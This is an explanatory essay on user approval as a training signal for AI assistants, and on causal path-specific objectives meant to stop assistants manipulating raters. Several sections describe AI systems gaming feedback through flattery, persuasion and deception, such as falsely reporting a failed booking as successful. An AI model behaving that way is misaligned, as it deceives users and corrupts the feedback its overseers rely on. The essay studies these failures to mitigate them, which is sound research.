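# User approval as training target and as a channel for manipulation in AI assistants

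## How user ratings train an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text a small piece at a time, which companies have trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. In part of that training, people judge the assistant's responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of response they approve of. Some of these people are paid to compare or score responses under written guidelines, and their judgements are called *annotator feedback*. Others are users of the assistant who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, leave a heart, or write back that the answer was wrong, and their responses are called *user feedback*.

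Users rate a reply after reading it, and reading it may have changed what they think or how they feel. A reply can therefore earn a better rating by being better or by influencing the user who rates it. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when an assistant agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *Feedback gaming* is a broader term for getting positive ratings by harmful means such as deception, manipulation or extreme sycophancy.

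### From predicting text to earning approval

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model practises predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not really answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and remarks about the 2009 calendar. A model that had gone through the later stages of training named Bush, gave the dates of the presidency and stopped.

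In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text consists only of requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. This teaches the model to answer requests. Because it learns by imitating good answers, however, it doesn't learn which of two decent answers people prefer, or which answers to avoid.

That is where ratings come in. It would be hopeless to ask a person to judge each of the vast number of responses a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings, and use its predictions instead. With annotators the raw material is usually a pair of responses to the same prompt and a note of which one the annotator preferred. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices under a simple rule:

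P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that A should win about 88% of the time.

A thumbs-up or a heart rates a single response instead of comparing two, so the reward model is trained differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta built a reward model from the heart reactions that users of its Meta AI chatbot left on messages. The team took a million responses and marked each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a response that got no reaction counted the same as one the user disliked. They then trained a smaller language model to estimate the probability of a heart. Hearts were so rare that the team raised their share of the training data to 10%.

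The last stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They need a limit like this because the reward model only approximates what people value, and enough optimisation against it will produce responses that score well but aren't good. Lambert calls this over-optimisation.

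Influence over users can affect this stage through the reward model, even if no user is present. If past users gave hearts to replies that flattered them, the reward model will have learned to score flattery highly, and the assistant will learn to produce it. This can happen without the assistant having a plan or any notion of a rater.

Some developers retrain an assistant repeatedly, each time on feedback about its latest version. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. Their training method learns from single responses labeled good or bad and needs no separate reward model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding assistant on signals from how real users react to its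 work. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

User approval is only one of the signals used to train current assistants. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a flattering update to its GPT-4o model, lists rewards meant to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules, and liked by users. How much harm a flawed approval signal can do depends partly on its weight relative to the other signals. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts either 0.1 or 0.3.

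### Users are not annotators

Companies buy annotator feedback from outside suppliers. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The buyer and supplier agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases, and the data then arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes working with platforms whose workers select preferred responses and test the models for safety.

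User feedback is free for the developer and arrives continuously. Williams and colleagues add that satisfied users are good for business and that feedback from individuals might let an assistant adapt to each user. Han and colleagues make the more principled argument that annotators apply priorities written down by researchers, which may differ from those of the people who use the product.

Ratings are sparse and hard to interpret, however. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that 1–3% of users give feedback such as thumbs. These users choose to rate, and there is no particular reason to think they resemble those who don't. They also follow no guidelines. A heart doesn't show whether the user liked a correct answer or a kind word, and a missing heart may mean only that the assistant rightly refused a request.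 Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes marked down valid refusals for this reason. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Companies collect rated conversations for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if users rate a response, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act for the model Claude Opus 5, has a similar provision for chats on which users send feedback through thumbs and feedback buttons. A company can train on a conversation without rewarding the assistant for the thumbs-up it received, and neither document states how much weight, if any, the rating itself carries.

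The most important difference here is who rates the reply. An annotator can judge a reply to someone else's question. Lambert records a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since separating the two roles might avoid sycophancy. Separating them is impractical in a long conversation, because every turn would have to wait for another person's rating. User feedback doesn't allow the separation, because the person rating the reply is the one it addressed.

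The assistant may also know a lot about that person. The Meta reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input along with the response, so it could learn that a reply pleases some kinds of users and not others. Some assistants also keep memories from earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. The assistant has much less information about an annotator who is rating responses to a stranger's prompt with a page of guidelines.

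### A business plan and a causal graph

Suppose a woman is about to leave her job to start a cake-delivery business, and she shows an assistant her plan. She will charge $30 a box, and ingredients and packing will cost $22. But she has forgotten the courier, who costs $11, so she would lose $3 on every box. She reads the assistant's reply and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The best reply tells her about the courier. Whether it also gets the best rating is another matter, and a causal graph helps to see why. In such a graph each variable is a point, and an *arrow* from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The basic graph for the woman's rating is a single line:

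**response → rater's state → rating → reward**

The *rater's state* is her beliefs, mood, trust and standards when she gives the rating. A *path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. A variable in the middle of a path is a *mediator*, because an effect passes through it. The rater's state is a mediator between the response and the rating. The last arrow stands for reward models and training.

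An *intervention* sets one variable from outside, overriding its usual causes, to see what changes. For example, a researcher could replace the assistant's reply with a blunter one, keep everything else the same, and see which button the user presses. A *counterfactual* concerns a case that has already happened. The user pressed thumbs-up after reading a page of praise, and the counterfactual question is which button she would have pressed if the reply had mentioned the courier. Nobody can observe the answer because she read only one reply, so estimating it requires a model of how she reacts.

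The single line leaves something out. Part of her verdict may depend on what the reply contains and not on any change that the reply makes in her. She wanted a table of monthly costs, there is a table of monthly costs, and she approves. A second arrow, running straight from response to rating, covers this:

**response → rating → reward**

Both paths lead to the same user rating, and ordinary training rewards the assistant for their combined effect on it. A *path-specific objective* would count an action's effect on reward only along chosen causal paths.

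### Three ways to an undeserved thumbs-up

*Flattery* pleases the user without needing to change her mind. If she hopes her plan is good, the reply tells her that it is, so the assistant only has to guess what she would like to hear. In one of the settings that Williams and colleagues built, simulated users ask about politics in words that reveal their opinions, and the assistant can gain approval by agreeing. Pure flattery uses the direct arrow, because the reply matches a wish the user already had. In practice, praise also lifts her mood, which is part of her state, so some of the effect takes the other path.

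With *persuasion*, the reply gets a higher rating by changing what she believes or wants. It might mention the courier, then argue that every serious company loses money on its early orders and that only timid people let this stop them. She no longer has doubts, and she judges the reply by a standard it gave her. Williams and colleagues also have a setting for this, in which a simulated user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If the user goes ahead, the experience is pleasant, so encouraging it may raise the assistant's ratings later in the conversation. They concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it isolates the mechanism.

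In *deception*, the assistant hides what happened. She asks it to check her costs against current courier prices, the look-up fails, and it assures her that the figures are correct. In the corresponding setting from Williams and colleagues, a user wants to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user cannot see the tool, so the assistant can earn a good rating by falsely reporting success.

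Deception and persuasion both change beliefs and can be hard to tell apart. One rough test is to imagine showing the user the full record of what the assistant did. If the assistant lied about the look-up, she would probably withdraw her approval. If it talked her into the plan by argument, the record would contain nothing she hadn't already read. A single reply can also do both. In the booking setting, for example, the assistant can hide the error and then try to talk the user out of the trip.

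Training can reward harmful replies more easily because users rate them before seeing the consequences. A user may approve of advice about her business within a minute or so, but if the business fails months later, no one asks her to rate the advice again. Harmful behaviour can also earn good ratings when only some users are susceptible to it. Williams and colleagues call a user *gameable* if harmful means can get that user to give positive feedback. An assistant that can recognise gameable users from the conversation might treat them differently from other users.

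### What a rating has to teach

If user feedback had no training value, developers could avoid the problem by discarding it. The evidence on its value is mixed, and most of it concerns what users write rather than the ratings they give by pressing a button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) extracted feedback from logs of real conversations and tested whether its content could improve a model. It helped on a set of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

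Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, are more optimistic. They had models revise faulty responses with and without user feedback. On complaints from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. Agreement was much better on responses with deliberately planted errors, where the small model fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without, but a model had also written that feedback. They also offer a reason for earlier disappointing results: when only the revision made with feedback had solved a real user's problem, an AI judge comparing the large model's two revisions preferred that one just 34% of the time.

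Users seem to notice faults that a model misses on its own, at least when they describe the faults. A thumbs-down alone gives far less information, though in OpenAI's experience it usually means that something went wrong.

A user who runs a cake business may know things about her customers that no annotator knows. Her rating can convey some of that knowledge only because it depends on what the assistant told her, but that dependence also allows the assistant to raise its rating by manipulating her. Can training use the part of her reaction that reflects the quality of the reply and ignore the part that comes from manipulation?

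## Causal theory: an objective that ignores influence on the rater

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a training objective that ignores a system's influence on the person rating it. They wrote mainly about recommendation systems, but an assistant trained on user ratings has the same structure, in which the system acts on a person and the person's reaction becomes its reward. Their method leaves the reward itself unchanged, but credits an action with all the reward it earns except what it earns by changing the person.

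### When influence pays

The proposal uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs like the ones above for the cake business, except that they mark some points as an agent's decisions and others as its reward. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which is roughly an incentive to influence something because doing so raises the reward. Consider a recommender that chooses posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Now suppose the recommender shows the posts that its optimal policy selects, but the user's opinions become what they would have been after some other set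 of posts. If the expected number of clicks changes, then the recommender's choices affect its reward by way of the user's opinions. In general, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

**E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]**

Here U is the total reward, X_d is the value X would take under d, and U(X_d) is the reward when X takes that value and everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made.

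Checking this directly would require numbers for everything in the diagram, but a graphical test needs only the arrows. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to the reward through X. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the test with a lecturer who wants good exam results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and attendance affects results, so attendance passes the test. Illness among the students also affects results, but the lecturer's decision can't change who falls ill, so there is no instrumental control incentive on illness.

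The test can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists. If users pressed thumbs-up on everything, an assistant would gain nothing by influencing them, whatever the graph looked like. Real users don't do that, and in the graph for the woman's rating, her state lies on a path from the response to the reward. Training the assistant on her rating may therefore give it an incentive to influence her.

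A second model could act as her adviser, reading the reply and warning her about errors or manipulation before she rates it, but she would still read the reply herself and it could still change her mind. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) draw a diagram of such a setup in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*. The adviser adds arrows from the response to the advice and from the advice to the rater, but removes none. Because the advice now lies on a path to the reward, the assistant may gain by misleading the adviser too. Carey and colleagues also worry that the two models might collude against the human.

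A good adviser could leave the assistant with nothing to gain from most manipulation. If the adviser always told the woman about the courier, the assistant would gain nothing by hiding him. But this protection lasts only as long as the adviser can keep up with the assistant. If the causal path through influence on the rater were removed, the assistant would have no incentive to manipulate her, however capable it became.

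### Delicate states

A different response would be to reward good influence and punish bad influence. Farquhar and colleagues' method is for cases where nobody can write such a reward. They call part of the world a *delicate state* if it is hard to specify a reward for (*subtle*) and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm (*manipulable*).

A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible way to rank its values, as with a person's political views, or the designers may not be trusted to write the ranking down. A good rule may be unenforceable, for example because the agent can alter the mechanism that would punish it. The law may forbid rewarding certain changes, such as moving an asset's price. Or designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

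The woman would clearly be better off knowing what the courier charges, but it is much less clear how much risk she should accept, how confident she should feel, or how far she should trust an AI assistant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

Removing the incentive to change a delicate state makes an agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives rough handling. They also borrow the distinction between accidents and attacks from computer security. Requiring users to type "Delete my repo" before a program deletes their files prevents accidents but does nothing to stop an attacker. Their method suits states that are unlikely to be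 damaged by accident but could be damaged deliberately.

They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. But no finite set of examples can show that a state is stable, since a single further example could show that it is not.

### Switching off a path

The method relies on a definition from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). Suppose a drug treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches.

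To settle this, the manufacturer needs to compare treated and untreated patients while each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Pearl calls the difference the *natural direct effect*. An experiment that gave every patient the same dose of aspirin wouldn't measure it, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. The natural direct effect can differ a lot from the effect at a fixed dose. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, even though the drug would work for that patient at a suitable fixed dose.

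Pearl extends this to any set of paths. The analyst chooses which arrows may carry the new action's effects. Along every other arrow, the next variable receives the value it would have received under a reference action. The *path-specific effect* is the resulting difference in the outcome compared with the reference action.

Farquhar and colleagues turn this effect into an objective to maximise. They divide the world into the delicate state Z and the rest, S, and choose a default action ā as the reference. Then they delete the arrows from the agent's action to Z. They also delete the arrows from S to Z, since the agent could otherwise influence Z by changing S. No directed path now runs from the action through Z to the reward, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

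Their Proposition 1 gives the resulting score for an action a:

**ordinary objective: U(a, Z(a))**

**path-specific objective: U(a, Z(ā))**

The agent takes action a in both cases, but in the second, the delicate state is what it would have been under the default action. Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect also subtracts the reward for the default action, but this is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. When the agent acts many times, the calculation also needs an assumption about the agent's later actions.

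### Estimating the default state

To use this objective, a developer needs a value for Z(ā), the state that didn't happen. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get one.

- A **policy baseline** starts from a policy that the developer trusts and works out how the delicate state would evolve under it. This is the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. For an assistant, the trusted policy would supply a *default response*, and the developer would predict the user's state after reading it.
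- A **state baseline** skips the policy and uses a rule for how the state tends to change by itself. A developer might know, for instance, how users' confidence usually shifts over a conversation.
- A **fixed state** assumes no change and uses the state from before the action. This is reasonable if the developer can record that state and expects it to change little.

In all three, the estimate must not depend on anything the action affects, or the deleted path comes back. In the extreme case, the developer fills in the state that the action actually produces, and the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

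Several earlier proposals are versions of this method. Farquhar and colleagues class decoupled approval, which collects feedback on a different action from the one the agent took, as a policy baseline. The frozen preference model in *Agent Incentives* is a fixed-state version. In that paper, Everitt and colleagues suggested training a model of the user's original opinions, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, because the frozen model wouldn't change with them. They warned that the predictions must be about the original user. A model that learns from people who have already read a series of posts will absorb the effect of those posts on their opinions. One remedy they mention is to learn how many clicks each post gets when offered individually.

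This warning matters for assistants because training against a fixed reward model closely resembles training against a frozen preference model. No causal path runs through anyone's state during training, so the graphical test detects no problem, even though the reward model already reflects the effects of influence on past users. The developer would have to remove that influence earlier, by training the reward model to predict how users would have rated each reply in their default state.

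The choice between a fixed state and a policy baseline can change what an agent does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a user. The reward settings mistakenly favour rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings to favour diamonds, but the agent can also change them itself. If the agent scores its plans by the current settings and ignores possible changes to them, it has no reason to tamper with them or avoid the user, but it may gather rocks until a correction arrives. If it instead scores its plans by the settings that would have existed under a default policy of going to the user and staying there, and it can predict the user's correction, it gathers diamonds. Similarly, the woman would have a different standard for judging the other replies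 if the default response told her about the courier than if it just thanked her for sharing her plan.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective in a toy setting they call barging. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path leads there, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three actions:

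| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent in this experiment uses the fixed-state estimate, so it evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path. On that assumption, barging achieves nothing and the short way has no value, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

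Earning less is the intended result, since the reward omits something people care about. In this example, a designer could have fixed the reward directly by adding a penalty of 11 for barging, which would make the ordinary agent's plan worth −1. But the example stands in for cases where nobody knows what to penalise.

The experiment also included an agent that acted at random 10% of the time, and so sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the path-specific agent took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after counting the penalty for accidental barging. The tutorial by Carey and colleagues contrasts path-specific objectives with *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for changing something and so make it try to avoid change. A path-specific objective only gives the agent no reason to cause change. This is an advantage with people, since an agent that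 tried to prevent change might stop users from developing new interests. But an assistant trained with a path-specific objective would have no incentive to correct a false belief that it had created by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective on a simulated recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. The team treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as fair to pursue, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Over 100 runs, all three estimates of the default state reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. The simulated users' preferences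 were unstable enough that some drift occurred even when the system recommended articles at random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it speeds up the drift whether or not it has an incentive to.

### One rated reply

For a single rated reply, the action is the response y, the default response is y₀, and the delicate state is the rater's state. Write Z(y) for her state after reading y, and R(y, z) for the rating that y gets from a rater in state z. The two objectives are then:

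**ordinary training: maximise E[R(y, Z(y))]**

**path-specific training: maximise E[R(y, Z(y₀))]**

This is Pearl's natural direct effect, apart from the constant. In the second line, the woman judges one reply with the beliefs, mood and standards that another reply would have left her with. Nobody can observe that rating, so the developer has to estimate it.

Some invented numbers show how the ranking of replies can change. The default response repeats her own figures, so she remains hopeful and unaware of the courier. The persuasive reply mentions the courier and argues that serious companies lose money on early orders. Once persuaded, she gives this reply a thumbs-up 90% of the time. In the default state, she still thinks a business should make money on each box and would give it a thumbs-up only 40% of the time. A third reply, containing the table of monthly costs she wanted all along,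 gets 70% in either state. Ordinary training therefore ranks the persuasive reply above the table, by 90 to 70, while path-specific training ranks the table higher, by 70 to 40.

Deception that works by creating a false belief also loses its advantage. An assurance that the courier prices are up to date earns nothing extra if the rater's state is taken to be what it would have been without the assurance. The drawback is that a correct warning earns nothing extra either, because the objective ignores every effect a reply has on the rater's beliefs.

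Flattery is harder for the method to handle because it works largely through the direct arrow, which the objective keeps. The objective removes only the extra approval that comes from lifting the rater's mood. An assistant trained this way could therefore still learn to agree with users' existing opinions, which is a large part of what people mean by sycophancy.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested a path-specific objective in a small game. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for the move that suits its strength. Under ordinary training, the player learned to always defend, which deceives the opponent whenever the player is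 weak. Under the path-specific objective, which ignores the effect of the player's move on the opponent's decision, it learned to retreat when weak. In a second game, where an agent could score only by influencing the other player, the agent trained on the path-specific objective learned nothing.

### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues state that an agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state may still affect it systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. The method removes a causal arrow only from the model used for training, so the causal link that arrow represents still exists in the real world.

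A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman (2021), *Counterfactual control incentives*, gave an example that illustrates both halves of this. A recommender chooses five posts in advance, and the user leaves as soon as they don't click on one. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts yield 2 clicks on average and five cat posts just under 1, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the recommender instead calculates as if opinions stay fixed, it gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click, which brings the expected total to about 0.66, and it shows cats. Removing the incentive has changed its behaviour. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the recommender would change them too, whatever its objective.

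An incentive is also different from an intention. *Agent Incentives* defines incentives by what optimal policies could gain, whereas *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. A real assistant is not optimal, and it is trained in several stages. If an earlier stage taught it to persuade, a later stage without the incentive would stop rewarding persuasion for its effect on the rater, but the assistant might well keep persuading out of habit.

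Armstrong and Gorman's own objection is more serious because it concerns influence that looks just like manipulation. Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons and chooses opponents for new players. A newcomer who loses to an expert with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces and buys one. To prevent this, the designers score each match as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed. But the player has also learned how to fight with a mace. This knowledge and the inflated ranking always appear together in the data, so the system can't determine which of them causes the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the knowledge, it will keep choosing opponents with maces, as it would have under the original objective.

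In the comments, the framework's developers agreed that removing the incentive does not make a variable safe from influence. They said they had added "instrumental" to the name partly to distinguish seeking control from exercising it as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger goes further, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

The same thing could happen with the woman and her cake business. Suppose a developer holds her beliefs about the plan at their default values but overlooks her trust in the assistant. A persuasive reply raises both her confidence in the plan and her trust, and a model trained on past ratings may attribute the higher rating to her trust. The assistant would then still earn approval for persuading her, because the developer didn't hold her trust fixed.

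## Causal theory: what is lost when the influence is removed

The obvious remedy for overlooking the woman's trust is to hold it fixed too. But a reply can also change her mood, her attention, her idea of what a business plan is for, and so on. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post argued that in the mobile game, each time the designers find another channel through which an opponent affects purchases and fix it at its default value, the system becomes less able to choose opponents that raise sales. Designers who wanted to fix every channel, the commenter added, could more simply pick opponents with a random number generator.

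With a rated reply, less of the effect is direct than the graph suggests. The direct arrow from response to rating covers cases like her approval of the table of monthly costs. But to approve of the table, she has to read it, recognise it as what she wanted and think well of it, all of which happens in her mind. The same commenter points out that a modeller can always expand an arrow into a chain of further variables, so a single arrow reflects the level of detail in the drawing and may stand for several steps.

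Write M(y) for everything in her mind after she reads reply y, and suppose that the reply can affect the rating only through M. The two objectives become:

**ordinary training: maximise E[R(M(y))]**

**with every path through her mind cut: maximise E[R(M(y₀))]**

The second line does not contain the candidate reply y, so every reply gets the score of the default response y₀. This cut removes all manipulation, but the model also learns nothing from the rating. A useful cut must therefore separate the part of her mind that registers what the reply is like from the part that the reply should get no credit for changing.

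### Five replies

An invented example shows how much depends on where the line goes. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up is

P(thumbs-up) = 0.2 + 0.5(v + b) + 0.3m

Let v be the reply's merit by the standards the user had before reading it, b the change in her judgement of its merit caused by reading it, and m the lift in her mood. She might receive any of five replies about the cake business. The non-answer thanks her for sharing her plan. The honest critique points out the missing courier, which she immediately recognises as a problem. The flattery praises her courage. The misleading persuasion argues that serious companies lose money on early orders. The true explanation is that she should count her own working hours as a cost, which she would have called irrelevant before reading the reply.

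| Reply | v | b | m | Nothing cut | b cut | b and m cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-answer | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Honest critique | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flattery | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Misleading persuasion | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True explanation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With nothing cut, persuasion ranks first and the honest critique fourth. Cutting b freezes her standards, so persuasion drops to the level of the non-answer. Flattery then ranks first, because she already liked praise and it works without changing her standards. Cutting only m would instead put persuasion back on top, with flattery at 0.30.

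When both paths are cut, the critique scores highest, which is a real improvement on ordinary training. But the true explanation has fallen to 0.30 along with the persuasion, and now scores no better than deception or a polite non-answer. The explanation and the persuasion both raised her rating by changing how she judged business plans, one for the better and one for the worse. Cutting that path removes the effect on the score whether the change was good or bad.

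Assistants already train on several signals, so a developer could add a separate reward for accuracy. This would break the tie between the explanation and the deception, but the critique is also accurate and would earn the same bonus, so the explanation would still score 0.20 below it. To rank the explanation first, the developer would have to restore the credit for changing the user's mind, but only where the change was for the better, which ratings alone can't show.

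How much is lost depends on what people use the assistant for. Someone who wants a spreadsheet reformatted already knows what a good result looks like, so nearly all the merit is in v. A student knows little about what a good result looks like, so little of the merit is in v.

### What experiments cannot separate

The table lists v, b and m, but a real developer sees only which button the user pressed. A misleading reply with v = 0.2 and b = 0.7 gets the same 65% as an excellent reply with v = 0.9 that doesn't change the user's standards. Perhaps a developer could distinguish the two with a good enough set of experiments.

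*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) works out when experiments can measure an effect along chosen paths. The paper calls an effect *identifiable* if one could calculate it from the results of all possible experiments on the variables in the graph. More data cannot determine the value of an effect that isn't identifiable, because at least two different values would fit the same results perfectly.

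Their condition concerns the variables that lie between a cause X and an outcome Y. The effect is not identifiable if there is some variable W with all three of the following:

- a path from X to W that the analyst keeps;
- a path from W to Y that the analyst keeps;
- a path from W to Y that the analyst cuts.

If there is no such variable, the effect is identifiable, as long as the variables in the graph have no hidden common causes.

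Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia then satisfies all three conditions. AZT causes it, it kills patients directly (a path the researcher keeps), and it leads them to take antibiotics (a path the researcher cuts). The calculation needs each patient's pneumonia as it is with AZT for the direct path, and as it would be without AZT for the antibiotics path. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because in their graph headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

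Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem for path-specific objectives, but their restatement reverses its condition, making the effect unidentifiable when there is *no* such variable. This looks like a wording mistake, because the example that follows uses the condition correctly and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the theorem as in the original.

They make an exception for effects that take only one time step. In their diagram, the action reaches the delicate state and the rest of the world by separate arrows, so the cut can come right at the action, before any variable has had the chance to feed both kinds of path. A single rated reply takes only one step, but it doesn't have this structure. The reply changes her standards mainly because she understands it, and her understanding also lets her see whether it is any good:

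**kept: response → understanding → rating**

**cut: response → understanding → standards → rating**

The user's understanding of the reply is a recanting witness, because the objective requires her to judge the content as someone who has understood the candidate reply, but by the standards she would have formed if she had understood only the default response. Leaving understanding out of the causal graph doesn't solve this, because it then becomes a hidden common cause of her standards and her rating.

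The proof uses two models that predict the same results for every experiment but give different values for the path-specific effect. To restate them in terms of users, suppose there are three equally common kinds of user, and each kind either follows a given reply or doesn't. In one population, the first kind follows only the new reply and the other two follow only the default reply. In another, the first kind follows both replies, the second follows only the default, and the third follows neither. In both populations, two thirds of users follow the default reply and one third follow the new one.

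Suppose that following a reply makes a user confident. Users press thumbs-up if they follow the reply or feel confident, and otherwise press a button at random. In both populations, the default response gets 83% approval and the new reply gets 67%. The path-specific objective scores the new reply as if users had the confidence that the default response would have given them. In the first population, every user either follows the new reply or would have been confident after the default, so the score is 100%. In the second, the third kind of user still presses at random, so the score is 83%. The new reply therefore beats the default in the first population and ties with it in the second, but no experiment can show which population the developer has. Giving each user both replies doesn't solve this, because having read the first reply could affect how they respond to the second.

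*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out a graph with a recanting witness, a second mediator and four paths from cause to outcome. Under standard assumptions, researchers can still identify the effect of each of the two paths that avoid the witness, but only the combined effect of the two that run through it. For a rated reply, a developer could learn how much approval comes from users understanding the reply, but not how much of that approval comes from recognising a good answer and how much from acquiring new standards.

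### Getting an estimate anyway

The theorem assumes nothing about the form of the relationships in the graph, so a developer who is willing to make assumptions about that form can avoid its conclusion. The simplest assumption is that all users understand a given reply in the same, known way. There is then only one kind of user, and the developer doesn't have to guess who would have understood what. The assumption may be nearly true for a short factual answer, but it is much less likely to hold for a page of business advice.

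Another option is to assume that what happens to a person under one reply is independent of what would have happened under another. In the example with three kinds of user, this assumption gives the new reply a definite score of 89%. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists an assumption of this kind among those that researchers use to identify one path-specific effect when they can observe the witness. But no experiment can check independence between two replies, because each person can read only one of them first. Independence is also implausible here, since a user who can follow one explanation of business costs can probably follow another.

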